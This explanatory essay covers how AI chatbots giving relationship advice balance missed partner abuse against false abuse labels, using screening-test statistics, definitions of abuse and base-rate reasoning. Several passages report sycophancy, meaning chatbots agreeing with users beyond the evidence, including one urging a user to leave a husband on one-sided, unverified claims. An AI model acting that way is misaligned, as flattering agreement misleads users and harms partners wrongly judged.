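# How AI Advisers Should Weigh Missed Abuse Against Wrongly Calling a Relationship Abusive

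## What people ask chatbots and how an answer can be wrong

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude give a lot of relationship advice, and some of the relationships people describe to them are abusive. Abuse by a current or former partner is usually called intimate partner violence (IPV), which covers physical, sexual or psychological harm, including controlling behaviour and stalking. Other users describe jealousy, sulking or a bad argument, which can look much the same as abuse in a few typed lines. A chatbot can therefore treat abuse as an ordinary rough patch, or tell someone that a rough patch is abuse.

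Take an invented message from a woman to a general-purpose chatbot:

> My boyfriend reads my phone. Last weekend I went to see a friend, and afterwards he didn't speak to me for two days. Is this normal?

Her message fits two different situations. Perhaps he watches who she talks to and punishes her for seeing friends. That would be part of coercive control, a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation, rules and threats that takes away a partner's freedom, with or without physical violence. Or perhaps they swapped passcodes years ago and look at each other's phones all the time, and he sulked because she missed his birthday dinner to see the friend.

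Surveys give a rough idea of how many people take personal problems to a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) gives a higher figure, but for a looser category. It reports that 27% of internet-using US adults have social interactions with AI and that 53% of those say they turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people, which is about one in seven internet-using adults.

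Many questions are as much about the user as the partner. McMaster University's *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice* gives the example "Am I the problem?" and notes that shame makes this hard to ask friends or family. Other users already know they are in trouble. Tech Policy Press' *For Survivors Using Chatbots, Delete Doesn't Always Mean Deleted* gives the example of someone asking whether an abuser can see her phone records. In *I'm Thinking of Ending Things*, Ungless and Sastry (2026) studied break-up conversations in two existing collections of chatbot logs and found that some users were trying to leave violent partners.

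Abuse can also appear in a request for writing help. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) includes a scripted message from a woman whose boyfriend wants to see her location at all times. She asks the chatbot to write him an apology letter saying that it is all her fault, and she does not ask whether anything is wrong.

### The four outcomes

A relationship is abusive or it isn't, and a reply either flags abuse or doesn't. (The first half of that sentence is a simplification, and so is the second, since a chatbot can also ask a question or express a mild concern. Two strengths of reply are enough to define the errors.)

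| | The relationship is abusive | The relationship is not abusive |
|---|---|---|
| **The reply flags abuse** | Correct warning | Wrong label |
| **The reply treats it as ordinary conflict** | Missed abuse | Correct reassurance |

Missed abuse is a false negative, and wrongly calling a relationship abusive is a false positive. To count these errors, researchers need a way to tell which relationships really are abusive. They use a reference standard, a fuller assessment that they treat as the truth. It used to be called the "gold standard", but *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that researchers have been moving away from that term because it suggests that the fuller assessment is beyond dispute.

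Three measures come out of the table, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines them for medical tests in general. Applied to abuse, they are:

- **Sensitivity:** the share of truly abusive cases that a test or model flags.
- **Specificity:** the share of non-abusive cases that it correctly leaves unflagged.
- **Positive predictive value:** the share of flagged cases that are truly abusive.

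Medical researchers have measured all three. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) advises American clinicians on which preventive tests to offer. Its *Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse of Older or Vulnerable Adults* (2025) recommends screening women of reproductive age for intimate partner violence (IPV), which means asking all of them, whether or not there are signs of abuse. Clinicians can use questionnaires such as HARK, which has four yes-or-no questions about the past year: whether a partner or ex-partner has humiliated or emotionally abused the woman, whether she has been afraid of them, whether they have raped her or forced her into sexual activity, and whether they have kicked, hit or otherwise physically hurt her.

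USPSTF puts HARK's sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 95%, and takes 15% as the share of women in US primary care who are experiencing IPV. Out of 100 such women, 15 have an abusive partner, and HARK flags 12 of them and misses 3. It also flags about 4 of the other 85. Of the roughly 16 women flagged, 12 have an abusive partner, a positive predictive value of about 74%. About one flag in four is wrong, even though HARK flags only one in twenty women without an abusive partner, because those women far outnumber the women who have one.

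### Why lowering one error usually raises the other

Sohal, Eldridge and Feder (2007), in *The sensitivity and specificity of four questions (HARK)*, tested the questionnaire on 232 women in general practice waiting rooms in east London. Their reference standard was the Composite Abuse Scale, a list of 30 abusive acts, and on that scale 53 of the women counted as abused. They recommend treating a single yes on HARK as a positive result. But a clinic could just as well insist on two or three, and the study reports the accuracy at each cut-off. Converted from percentages into women, the results are these:

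| Yes answers needed for a flag | Abused women missed (of 53) | Other women wrongly flagged (of 179) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 26 | 3 |
| 3 | 39 | 0 |

Requiring two yeses instead of one spares six women a wrong flag but misses sixteen more who have an abusive partner. The sample is small, and the true sensitivity at one yes could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90%. Even so, the stricter rule can never find more cases, because every woman it flags would also be flagged at one yes.

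*How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* explains that a test produces a measurement, and somebody has to choose the value at which the result counts as positive. Raising that value gives fewer positive results, but those that remain are more likely to be right. A chatbot has no score sheet, but in practice it has a cut-off too, which is the amount of suspicion at which its replies start to mention abuse. Training and instructions move that point whether or not the developer had abuse in mind. A cut-off can exist without anyone writing it down. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) cites the legal scholar Elizabeth Schneider's account of the home as a place where the bar for public intervention has been higher than elsewhere, even where the law formally allowed someone to step in.

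The invented message illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a hundred women send exactly those three sentences, and some of them have abusive partners. Because the messages are identical, a model that sees only the text cannot tell the two groups apart, however its instructions are worded. If it flags abuse every time, it misses no abuse but wrongly labels every relationship in which the partner was only sulking. If it never flags abuse, it wrongly labels no relationship but misses every abusive one. If it flags half of the messages at random, it misses about half of the abusive relationships and wrongly labels about half of the others.

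Asking a further question can reduce both errors at once. If the chatbot asks what happens when a woman refuses to let her partner look at her phone, one woman may answer that he shrugs, and another that he takes it out of her hand and she has stopped refusing. The chatbot can then tell some of the cases apart, so it can miss less abuse and also wrongly call fewer relationships abusive. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates how well someone can tell cases apart from where they set their threshold for acting. *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage* applies it to doctors deciding which injured patients to transfer. How severe the injuries look to a doctor forms one distribution for patients who need a transfer and another for those who don't. The doctor's threshold determines how the errors divide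 between the two groups, while the distance between the distributions determines how many errors there are to divide. *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse* uses the same framework for professionals who judge whether someone is financially exploiting an older person.

A better model can also distinguish abusive relationships from others more accurately by reading the same words more skilfully. So the trade-off between missing abuse and wrongly calling a relationship abusive holds for a given model with given information, and a chatbot criticised as "too suspicious" or "not suspicious enough" may actually be unable to tell the cases apart. More text does not always provide more information. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how chatbots can disempower their users, describes a user who wrote more than forty messages about a husband, calling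 him a covert narcissist and a poisoner. The chatbot encouraged the user to leave at once, without verifying the claims. Leaving was good advice if the husband was a poisoner, but the messages all came from the same person and did not make it much easier to find out whether he was.

### How a chatbot differs from a clinic questionnaire

It would be convenient to take HARK's accuracy figures and apply them to chatbots. The situations differ too much for that.

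A clinician chooses which screening questions to ask, whereas a chatbot user chooses what to describe. USPSTF notes that people may not disclose abuse unless someone asks them directly, and sometimes not even then. The woman whose boyfriend reads her phone has answered none of the four HARK questions. She hasn't said whether she is afraid of him, for example. On a completed questionnaire, the lack of a yes means no, but in a chat it may only mean that the subject hasn't come up. Her message fits the longer Composite Abuse Scale only a little better. That scale includes a partner who stops a woman socialising with her female friends, but it has no item for reading her messages. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) reports that abusive partners frequently use phones and shared accounts to monitor their victims.

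Questionnaires and chatbots both rely on one partner's account, but people use them differently. The HARK questionnaire asks a woman what has happened to her, and a yes leads to a conversation about help. Chatbot users often want a judgment of the other person. Steven Buchwald, who runs a counselling practice in Manhattan, warns in *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (2026) that chatbots can sound authoritative without knowing the history of the relationship or the other partner's view. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, found that 12% of the conversations in which users wanted personal guidance were about relationships. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives "definitely gaslighting" as an example of a verdict that a model should not reach from one side's account. In Bustle's *It's Not You, It's AI*, a woman whose boyfriend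 had consulted ChatGPT about her says, "He would only tell it the bad things."

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user more than the evidence warrants, makes the problem worse and can produce either error. A chatbot can miss abuse by agreeing with a woman who says everything is her fault, or wrongly call a relationship abusive by agreeing with someone who has listed only a partner's failings. Some users try to correct for this themselves. For *Chat, Should I Leave Him?*, Tseng and Liang (2026) collected 90 prompts from 25 people who use AI for relationship advice and interviewed 17 people, who described prompting tactics for getting around the AI's limits.

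A positive screen in a clinic is a first step, and USPSTF ties the benefit of screening to the evaluation and support that follow. A clinician who talks to the four or so women HARK wrongly flags has a chance to find the mistake. A chatbot's reply may be the last step, with nobody checking it afterward. Even developers can learn little from transcripts about how people acted on the advice, as Anthropic acknowledges.

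The user may also be the other partner. In the invented case, the boyfriend might write that his girlfriend went off to see a friend and he needed a couple of days to calm down, then ask whether that was so bad, without mentioning the phone. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) includes sample prompts drawn from relationship problems on social media. One is from a person who stays jealous despite constant reassurance, and another is from a person who keeps silent to avoid conflict. Either person could be a controlling partner, or an anxious one who controls nobody. Some users plainly have worse aims. The podcast episode *Weaponising AI* (2025) reports on abusers who feed ChatGPT intimate details about their partners and get back "performance reviews" to shame them with. HARK does not include questions for the person doing the harm.

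Privacy is another difference, and it is pressing in the example because a man who reads her phone may read the reply. Sohal and colleagues excluded women who had another adult or a child over four with them, and turned away a practice that had no private room. A chatbot cannot see who is in the room. *Internet Safety*, from the US National Domestic Violence Hotline, warns that someone can monitor a phone without its owner knowing, and that nobody can ever completely erase a device's history. *Considerations of Using AI Chatbots* adds that an abuser with access to the phone could see any safety plan the user has discussed with a chatbot. *Chat with Survivors* (2019), from the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), tells human advocates who work by chat to begin every conversation by asking about safety and whether the survivor worries that someone is monitoring the device. Even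 a correct warning can put her in danger if he sees it, a risk the table of four outcomes does not include.

Finally, there is scale. A doctor who is slow to suspect abuse misses it among that doctor's own patients, and a colleague down the corridor may be quicker. One model carries the same habits into every conversation. In a million conversations about relationships that are not abusive, a drop of one percentage point in specificity means 10,000 more wrong labels. Chang and colleagues call a language model a system that can "misrecognise at scale". Asking it again is a poor second opinion, since the second answer comes from the same habits as the first. People need not even go looking for a chatbot to get its opinion, because companies have built these models into the search engines and forums where survivors look for help. (Scale does have an upside here. A developer who fixes a bad habit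 fixes it for everyone.)

Survivors can also use specialised chatbots, such as Ruth, which the National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends. Someone who opens Ruth has presumably already wondered about abuse. General-purpose assistants are a harder case because their users include people who have never considered whether their relationship is abusive and people whose relationship isn't. Most of the evidence concerns women and their intimate partners. Of the 17 studies of screening accuracy that the USPSTF reviewed, only one recruited men. The panel also judged the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against screening older adults at risk from their carers.

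In the case of the woman with the phone, it is an open question how likely abuse must be to justify a given reply. This threshold may be much lower for asking her another question than for telling her she is in an abusive relationship. Someone has to set these thresholds for millions of people at once, and it matters who sets them and what evidence they use.

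## Where ordinary conflict ends and abuse begins

Suppose Anna, Beth and Carla are three of the women who sent the message about the phone, and each had said more.

- Anna and her boyfriend have known each other's passcodes for years, and both of them look. She left his birthday dinner early to see the friend, they shouted at each other about it, and he sulked for two days.
- Beth's boyfriend reads her messages most evenings but won't let her see his. She has told him it's insulting. She isn't afraid of him, and she sees her friends when she likes.
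- Carla's boyfriend reads her messages every evening and questions her about each name. His silences frighten her, so she has almost stopped seeing people, and last weekend was her first visit to a friend in five months. He has never hit her or shouted at her.

Most people would probably say that Anna had a row and Carla is in trouble, but they might well disagree about Beth. A reference standard needs a rule that settles all three cases. The rule could be based on what the partner did, how much freedom the woman has lost, or how his behaviour affects her. These options give different answers for the three women.

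### Counting acts

The best-known list of acts is the Conflict Tactics Scales, which the American sociologist Murray Straus developed in the 1970s. *Conflict Tactics Scale* (2024), a page from the Society for Sex Therapy and Research (SSTAR), reprints the questions. The revised version from the 1990s has 39 items, and people report how often in the past year they did each thing and how often their partner did. The items range from explaining one's side of a disagreement, through insults and shouting, to choking and using a knife or gun. The attraction is that people can report specific acts, such as a slap, without having to decide what "abuse" means.

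Researchers still have to decide how many acts make a case. Straus (2004), in *Scoring the CTS2 and CTSPC*, recommends starting with the simplest score, which requires only one act in the past year. That is workable for physical assault, where Straus expects 70% to 90% of people outside clinics to score zero. It is much less useful for psychological aggression, since one shout would qualify. For psychological aggression, Straus suggests that researchers may want a higher threshold, such as 3, 5 or 10 instances, and leaves the choice to them.

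Anna's relationship rates worst under the single-act rule. Shouting is on the list, so she and her boyfriend both count as having committed psychological aggression. Reading a partner's phone and isolating her are not on the list. Doing something "to spite" a partner is, so Carla's boyfriend scores zero unless she thinks he went silent to spite her. The 1985 version would have counted all three boyfriends as verbally aggressive, because it included "sulked or refused to talk about an issue," an item the revision dropped.

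Ford-Gilboe, Wathen and colleagues (2016), in *Development of a brief measure of intimate partner violence experiences*, describe two common criticisms of the Conflict Tactics Scales: that they treat violence as gender-neutral "conflict" between partners, and that many items describe violence below the level associated with poor health. Straus partly answers the second criticism by telling clinicians to look at the individual answers as well as the total, since a slap and a punch have different implications. The scales record how couples behave in conflicts, which makes them a poor definition of abuse, because one partner may control the other without any conflict.

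### Loss of freedom

Evan Stark, another American sociologist, objected to counting incidents. His paper *Re-presenting battered women* (2012) criticises laws and services for equating partner abuse with separate assaults or threats. His book *Coercive Control* (2007) describes men who dictated how their partners dressed, spoke and worked, and made them keep food logs. Stark saw this as a crime against liberty more than a crime of assault. *Evan Stark Obit* (Veteran Feminists of America, 2024) quotes the book's phrase for the main method, "the micro-regulation of everyday behaviors", and lists others, including cutting off a woman's access to money, food, communication and transport.

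Carla's relationship looks abusive on this definition, even though her boyfriend has never been violent. Anna's does not, and Beth's is hard to place. Beth's boyfriend may read her phone but she may not read his, which is the sort of rule Stark had in mind. So far it has limited her little, since she sees her friends and tells him what she thinks. He could be starting to take control of her life, or he could be an insecure man with an obnoxious habit. Because the definition depends on a pattern, an adviser needs either time or a good history to tell which.

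Writers also differ on how much coercive control depends on violence. Stark describes violence as part of the strategy, alongside threats and isolation. In CREVAWC (2022), a brief from a Canadian research centre on violence against women and children, coercive control can occur without physical violence, but the survivor must find the threat of violence credible. To apply that definition, a researcher would have to know what Carla thinks might follow the silence.

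Culture also affects what people see as controlling. Chang and colleagues note that partners who want to track a woman's location usually present the tracking as love, worry or protection, and that people in Chinese contexts often read possessive control as devotion. Two careful readers could therefore agree on all the facts about Beth's boyfriend and still disagree about whether he is controlling her.

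### Violence without a pattern of control

None of the three women has described physical violence. Suppose Anna's boyfriend had shoved her during the birthday row, and nothing else about the relationship had been different.

The sociologist Michael Johnson would call this situational couple violence, meaning violence that grows out of a particular argument, with no wider pattern of control. Johnson separates it from coercive controlling violence, in which one partner uses violence as one of several means of dominating the other. (Johnson's typology also includes violent resistance, in which the dominated partner hits back. A count of acts alone would record both of them as violent.)

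Johnson proposed the distinction in 1995 to explain why general surveys using the Conflict Tactics Scales found that women hit their partners about as often as men did, while shelters and courts mostly saw women whom men had beaten. Johnson argued that researchers using these different sources were looking at different kinds of violence. Johnson later reanalyzed interviews from 1970s Pittsburgh, sorting violent husbands by how many other controlling tactics their wives reported. Controlling violence made up 11% of the husbands' violence in the general survey sample, 68% in the court sample and 79% in the shelter sample. Ford-Gilboe and colleagues accept a similar distinction and cite research linking violence that accompanies coercion and control to a greater risk of injury and death.

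These figures are good evidence that shelters and surveys reach different people, but weaker evidence for two separate types. Control comes in degrees, so researchers have to choose how many tactics make a relationship "controlling", and a different cutoff would reclassify the couples near it. A single interview may also take place before the control becomes obvious. The legal scholar Joan Meier has questioned both the empirical support for the typology and its use in custody disputes, where a court may treat a "situational" assault as minor.

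Situational violence can be dangerous, and Johnson never said otherwise. A shove at the top of a flight of stairs can kill, whatever the reason for it, so it is a mistake to treat this category as ordinary conflict. The row Anna described had no violence, threats or control. With the shove added, it involves intimate partner violence, and a chatbot would be missing abuse if it called the row normal. It would also be wrong to tell her she was living under coercive control, because nothing in her account suggests it.

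### Fear and injury

Another approach defines abuse by its effects on the victim. HARK includes a question about being afraid of a partner, and the revised Conflict Tactics Scales include injuries. In England and Wales, an offence created in 2015 covers controlling or coercive behaviour only if it is repeated or continuous and has a serious effect, such as making the victim fear violence on at least two occasions.

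Carla meets a simple test of fear, while Anna and Beth do not. The test suits a chatbot because the user is the best available witness to whether she is afraid. But fear is an imperfect guide to the partner's behaviour. Someone whose last boyfriend beat her may be frightened by a new one who has only raised his voice, and someone who has spent ten years avoiding trouble may feel calm. Injury is an imperfect guide too, because it depends partly on luck, as in the stairs example.

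Researchers disagree about whether to measure the effects of abuse separately from the acts. The Composite Abuse Scale's developers, whose 30-item list served as the reference standard for HARK, once asked women how upset each act had made them. According to Safer Families' *Reliability and validity*, the answers tracked the frequency of the acts so closely that the developers recommend leaving upset out of the score. Ford-Gilboe and colleagues, who shortened the scale, say that injuries and health problems need to be measured separately. They also compared the original scale with a measure of coercive control in 353 women and found a correlation of about 0.5. Women who scored high on one tended to score high on the other, but each score accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the other, too little for the two measures to be interchangeable.

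| | Anna: mutual access and a row | Beth: one-way checking, no fear | Carla: checking, isolation and fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acts** (revised Conflict Tactics Scales, any psychological aggression) | Counts, for both partners | Probably doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |
| **Loss of freedom** | Not abuse | Unclear | Abuse |
| **Fear or injury** | Not abuse | Not abuse | Abuse |

### Moving the cut-off

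The Composite Abuse Scale also lists acts, but its developers chose them with abuse in mind, and shouting is not included. *Does leaving an abusive partner lead to a decline in victimization?* gives the points for how often each act occurs: 0 for never, 1 for once, 2 for several times, 3 for once a month, 4 for once a week and 5 for daily. The total can reach 150.

Sohal and colleagues counted a woman as abused if she scored 3 or more, a cut-off that they call preliminary. Demirok, Akça and colleagues (2026), in *Intimate Partner Violence and Mental Well-Being Among Married Women*, report that the scale's manual also gives a cut-off of 7, which is meant to reduce false positives. *Factors related to autonomy among Lebanese women* goes the other way with the 15-item short form: only women who answered zero to everything counted as not abused. Applied to the original scale, the three rules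 would work like this:

| What her partner did in the past year | Score | Any act | 3 or more | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slapped her once | 1 | Abused | Not abused | Not abused |
| Told her she was stupid, once a month | 3 | Abused | Abused | Not abused |
| Told her she was stupid and tried to keep her from her family, each once a week | 8 | Abused | Abused | Abused |
| Used a knife on her once | 1 | Abused | Not abused | Not abused |

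The result in the last row looks absurd, but the scale has a remedy. Its four subscales have their own cut-offs, and a single point meets the cut-off on the one that includes weapons and rape. But researchers don't agree on the other subscale cut-offs. One slap meets the physical abuse cut-off of 1 used in *Your Skin Crawled Every Time He Touched You*, but not the cut-off of 2 used in *The association between intimate partner violence, psychiatric morbidity amongst pregnant women*.

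Anna and Beth would score zero on the full scale, but Carla's score is uncertain. The phone checking earns no points, and the 2016 short form didn't add an item for it, although it extended harassment to texts, email and social media. The item about not letting her socialise with female friends is harder to answer. Carla's boyfriend has never forbidden anything, because his silences are enough to stop her, so it's unclear whether she should answer "never" or "daily". Frequency is also a poor measure of a rule she is too afraid to break. If he had forbidden her once, in January, and she had obeyed ever since, the literal answer would be "only once", worth one point.

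Experts had trouble with this item too. Ford-Gilboe and colleagues asked 31 of them to rate a slightly reworded version of the scale and mark up to 15 items as essential to the idea of intimate partner violence. Thirty chose the item about using a weapon, and 21 chose the one about trying to keep a woman from her family. Only nine chose the one about not wanting her to socialise with female friends, and fewer than half thought it was clear. Several said they had favoured physical acts because those were less ambiguous, not because they mattered more. A reference standard built this way will tend to work best for the abuse that is easiest to describe.

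A published error rate therefore depends on which relationships the study counts as abusive. In the HARK study, a woman who scored 4 on the longer scale and answered yes to one HARK question counted as correctly flagged. With a cut-off of 7, she would have counted as wrongly flagged, even with the same relationship and the same answers. Error rates can also vary with the severity of the abuse. Sohal and colleagues cite an evaluation in which HARK's parent questionnaire picked up 61% of severe physical violence and 32% of minor physical violence, as measured by the revised Conflict Tactics Scales.

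A deeper problem is that the same woman filled in both HARK and the longer scale. The comparison shows how well four answers predict thirty, and a woman who conceals abuse on one form will probably conceal it on the other. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the measurement properties of intimate partner violence screening instruments*, reviewed 18 questionnaires for the general population and judged that most studies had tested them inadequately against an outside standard. They considered four usable for now. The questionnaires still have some value, but researchers usually count a relationship as "truly abusive" when the respondent scores above the cutoff on a longer questionnaire.

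### Have the words grown too wide?

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychologists had been widening their concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying and trauma. He called this "concept creep". A concept creeps sideways when it takes in a new kind of harm, as "abuse" did when it grew from physical and sexual harm to include emotional abuse and neglect. It creeps downwards when it takes in milder cases of the same kind of harm.

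Both directions appear in the definitions above. Stark's coercive control extends abuse sideways, to surveillance and rules. Lowering the cut-off on the Composite Abuse Scale from 7 to 3 extends it downwards, to lower scores. Other revisions have narrowed what counts. Straus and colleagues removed sulking from their list, and the short form of the Composite Abuse Scale dropped an item about a partner who "became upset" about late dinners or housework. Only four of the 31 experts had rated that item essential, and one objection was that "upset" covers everything from disappointment to violence.

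"Gaslighting" is the clearest case from everyday speech. The word comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, in which a husband tries to convince his wife that she is going mad. Specialists still use it in roughly that sense, and *Defining control in law* calls it a hallmark of coercive control. Popular use is much looser. By the time Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2022, the dictionary had recorded a broader meaning, close to grossly misleading someone for one's own advantage. By that definition, a partner who lies about where he was last night is gaslighting. There is little research on how people apply the word. Klein, Li and Wood (2023) collected accounts from 65 people who said that a partner had gaslit them. These accounts help to describe the experience, but they can't show how often people use the word for an ordinary lie or a difference of memory.

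Defenders of broader definitions reply that people can't report a harm they have no name for. Chang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who calls this lack of concepts hermeneutical injustice. In Fricker's best-known example, an American university employee in the 1970s left her job over a superior's advances but couldn't explain why to the benefits office, because the term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist. Haslam doesn't deny that broadening a concept can help in this way.

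Both sides have a point, and a chatbot can respect both by focusing on the behaviour rather than the word used for it. If a user writes that her boyfriend is gaslighting her, the useful information is what he said. He may just remember a conversation differently, or he may tell her most days that she is crazy and have started telling her family the same. Telling her and telling her family are both items on the Composite Abuse Scale.

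### What a model can establish from text

A language model can match the acts in a message to any of these lists, probably well. It can also pick up signs of lost freedom if the user mentions them, such as "I've stopped seeing people" or the fact that only one partner checks the other's phone. It can take a user's word that she is afraid.

The original three-sentence message contains almost none of this, so it fits Anna's, Beth's and Carla's relationships equally well. Even with the fuller versions, a model can't check how often something happened or find out what the user left out because she was ashamed of it or had stopped noticing it.

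The researchers who grade the model face the same limits. They can write the case themselves, as Chang and colleagues did with their script about the apology letter, which they treated as coercive control from the start. Their coders agreed closely on whether a reply named the control, but did not judge the relationship itself. The boyfriend in the script would probably score zero on the revised Conflict Tactics Scales. Researchers can also collect real posts and ask people to label them. Those people see only what the model sees, so the result measures whether the model agrees with them, and they may be wrong.

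The choice of definition matters a great deal in cases like Beth's, though it may not matter much in cases like Carla's, which would worry any sensible labeller. If a chatbot tells Beth that her boyfriend is abusive, a researcher who follows Stark might count that as a correct warning, while one who requires fear or injury would count it as an error. A test with many cases like hers should report the model's errors under each definition separately.

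## How likely abuse is, given what the user has said

The message about the phone fits Anna, Beth and Carla equally well, but an adviser can still estimate how likely abuse is once the term is defined. The estimate depends on how common abuse is among people who ask this kind of question, and on how much more likely people in abusive relationships are to send this message than people in ordinary ones.

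The figures in this example are assumptions, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose 1,000 women ask a chatbot about their boyfriends, and 200 of them have an abusive partner. If 60 of those 200 and 80 of the other 800 write that their boyfriend reads their phone and goes silent after they see a friend, the chatbot receives 140 such messages, 60 of them from women with an abusive partner. The probability of abuse given this message is therefore 60 out of 140, or about 43%.

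This is Bayes' rule, and it is often quicker to use with odds. The message comes from 30% of the women with an abusive partner and 10% of the others. It is three times as common in the first group, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. Before the message, the odds of abuse were 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives 3 to 4, which is again a probability of 43%. The message has more than doubled the probability of abuse, from 20%, but abuse is still less likely than not. This is because such a message is only three times as common in abusive relationships, and there were four times as many women without an abusive partner to begin with.

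### Forgetting the base rate

When people judge how likely something is, they often ignore how common it is to begin with. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely it was that each man was an engineer. They told 85 people that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another 86 that the pool had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The average estimates were 50% and 55%, but someone who put a sketch at 50% with the first pool should have put it at about 84% with the second.

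The same people used the pool correctly when they had no sketch, answering 30% and 70%. Another sketch described Dick, who was 30, married, able, motivated and popular with colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote it to contain no information about Dick's job, so the right answers were still 30% and 70%, but the median answer in both groups was 50%. A worthless description was enough to make people ignore the pool. Two days of silence could have the same effect on someone reading the phone message, if sulking is as common in ordinary relationships as in abusive ones.

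Experts make this mistake too. Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, asked American physicians how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. They knew that 1% of the women had cancer, that the test found 80% of cancers, and that it wrongly flagged 9.6% of healthy women. About 95 in 100 physicians answered roughly 75%. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 healthy women. The right answer is therefore 8 out of 103, or about 8%.

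Counts make this easier to see, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) argued in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, where they call counts of this kind natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that physicians did better with frequencies than with percentages, but only 46% reached the correct answer with frequencies.

*Presentation and Content* (Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, 1988) questions whether people are as bad at using base rates as the engineer experiment suggests. It points out that the problem tests this only if people think of each sketch as a random draw from the pool. Outside a laboratory, they may have good reason not to. The woman with the phone, for example, wrote because something was bothering her, so she is not a random draw from all women with boyfriends.

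It is also unclear which base rate applies to her, because she belongs to several groups, each with its own rate of abuse: women, women with boyfriends, women who ask a chatbot about their boyfriends, and women who ask whether a boyfriend's behaviour is normal. The narrower groups are more relevant, but researchers have mostly measured the broad ones. An adviser can also easily count the same fact twice. If it starts from the rate of abuse among women whose partners read their phones, it can't then treat the fact that her boyfriend reads her phone as further evidence.

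This is a good reason to distrust any single base rate, but not to leave base rates out. Someone who learns that a sign is three times as common in abusive relationships and concludes that abuse is 75% likely has implicitly assumed a base rate of 50%.

### How common abuse is

Estimates of how common intimate partner violence is vary with whom researchers asked and about what period. *Screening for Intimate Partner Violence and for Caregiver Abuse*, a 2025 evidence review by Feltner, Peat and colleagues for the US Preventive Services Task Force, reports that 7% of US women and 7% of US men experienced it in the past year. Over a lifetime, the shares are 47% of women and 44% of men. In the studies that tested screening questionnaires, between 10% and 29% of participants were experiencing violence or had experienced it in the past year.

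None of these figures is the rate of abuse among people who ask a chatbot about their partner. The 7% covers adults in general, including single people and contented couples who have no reason to ask. The 47% includes relationships that ended decades ago, but the woman is asking about her current boyfriend. The questionnaire studies mostly took place in clinics, where women had come about their health rather than their relationships, and the review covered only screening of people without recognised signs of abuse.

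The base rate also depends on what counts as abuse. *Using machine learning to estimate the incidence rate of intimate partner violence* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) estimates rates for China from a national survey, with a model used to fill in missing answers. It puts physical violence at 7%, verbal violence at 14% and "cold violence", a Chinese term for hostile withdrawal such as refusing to speak to a partner, at 21%. So the base rate for the phone message might triple if two days of silence counts. Chen and colleagues also warn that surveys tend to underestimate abuse because victims are reluctant to disclose it.

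Abuse should be more common among people who ask whether their partner's treatment of them is normal, because people who are happy with it have little reason to ask. *Detecting Patterns of Intimate Partner Violence* (Zhang, Fang and Krishnakumar, 2026) reports that survivors increasingly look for help on social media, and the same is probably true of chatbots. Sohal and colleagues cite evidence that partner violence is more common among women seeking primary care than in community surveys of the same populations. The rate can be much higher in some groups. *Screening on Perpetration and Victimization of Intimate Partner Violence (IPV)* (Kraanen, Vedel and colleagues, 2013) reports that about half of addiction patients with a partner had suffered or committed partner violence in the past year.

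Other factors may lower the rate of abuse among people who ask a chatbot whether a partner's behaviour is normal. Asking is easy, so people can ask about quarrels too small to take to a friend, let alone a doctor. And a woman whose partner reads everything on her phone may not dare to type the question. The rate is probably still above 7%, but there is no good basis for choosing between, say, 15% and 40%. Almost the only support for the example's 20% is that it falls within the range of the questionnaire studies.

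### How much a good question can add

A chatbot can't change the base rate, but it can ask the woman something else. Screening questionnaires give some idea of how much a good question is worth. Besides HARK, the four-question test from east London, Feltner and colleagues cover several others:

- The Woman Abuse Screening Tool (WAST) has eight questions. The first two are about how much tension there is in the relationship and how hard the couple find it to work out arguments.
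- HITS takes its name from the four things it covers, which are whether a partner hurts, insults, threatens or screams at the person.
- STaT has three questions, about whether a partner has pushed or slapped the woman, threatened her with violence, or thrown, broken or punched things.

The accuracy figures below come from the review, and the other columns are calculated from them. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is the sensitivity divided by the share of non-abusive cases that the test wrongly flags.

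| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Flags that are right at a 7% base rate | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARK | 80% | 95% | 16 | 55% | 80% | 94% |
| WAST | 87% | 89% | 7.9 | 37% | 66% | 89% |
| HITS (female veterans) | 78% | 80% | 3.9 | 23% | 49% | 80% |
| STaT | 94% | 38% | 1.5 | 10% | 27% | 60% |

At a base rate of 7%, 70 of every 1,000 women have an abusive partner. WAST flags 61 of them and 102 of the other 930, so 37% of its flags (61 of 163) are right. At a base rate of 50%, it flags 435 of the 500 women with an abusive partner and 55 of the other 500, so 89% of its flags are right. A woman could therefore give the same eight answers in both groups, and abuse would be less likely than not in the first but very likely in the second.

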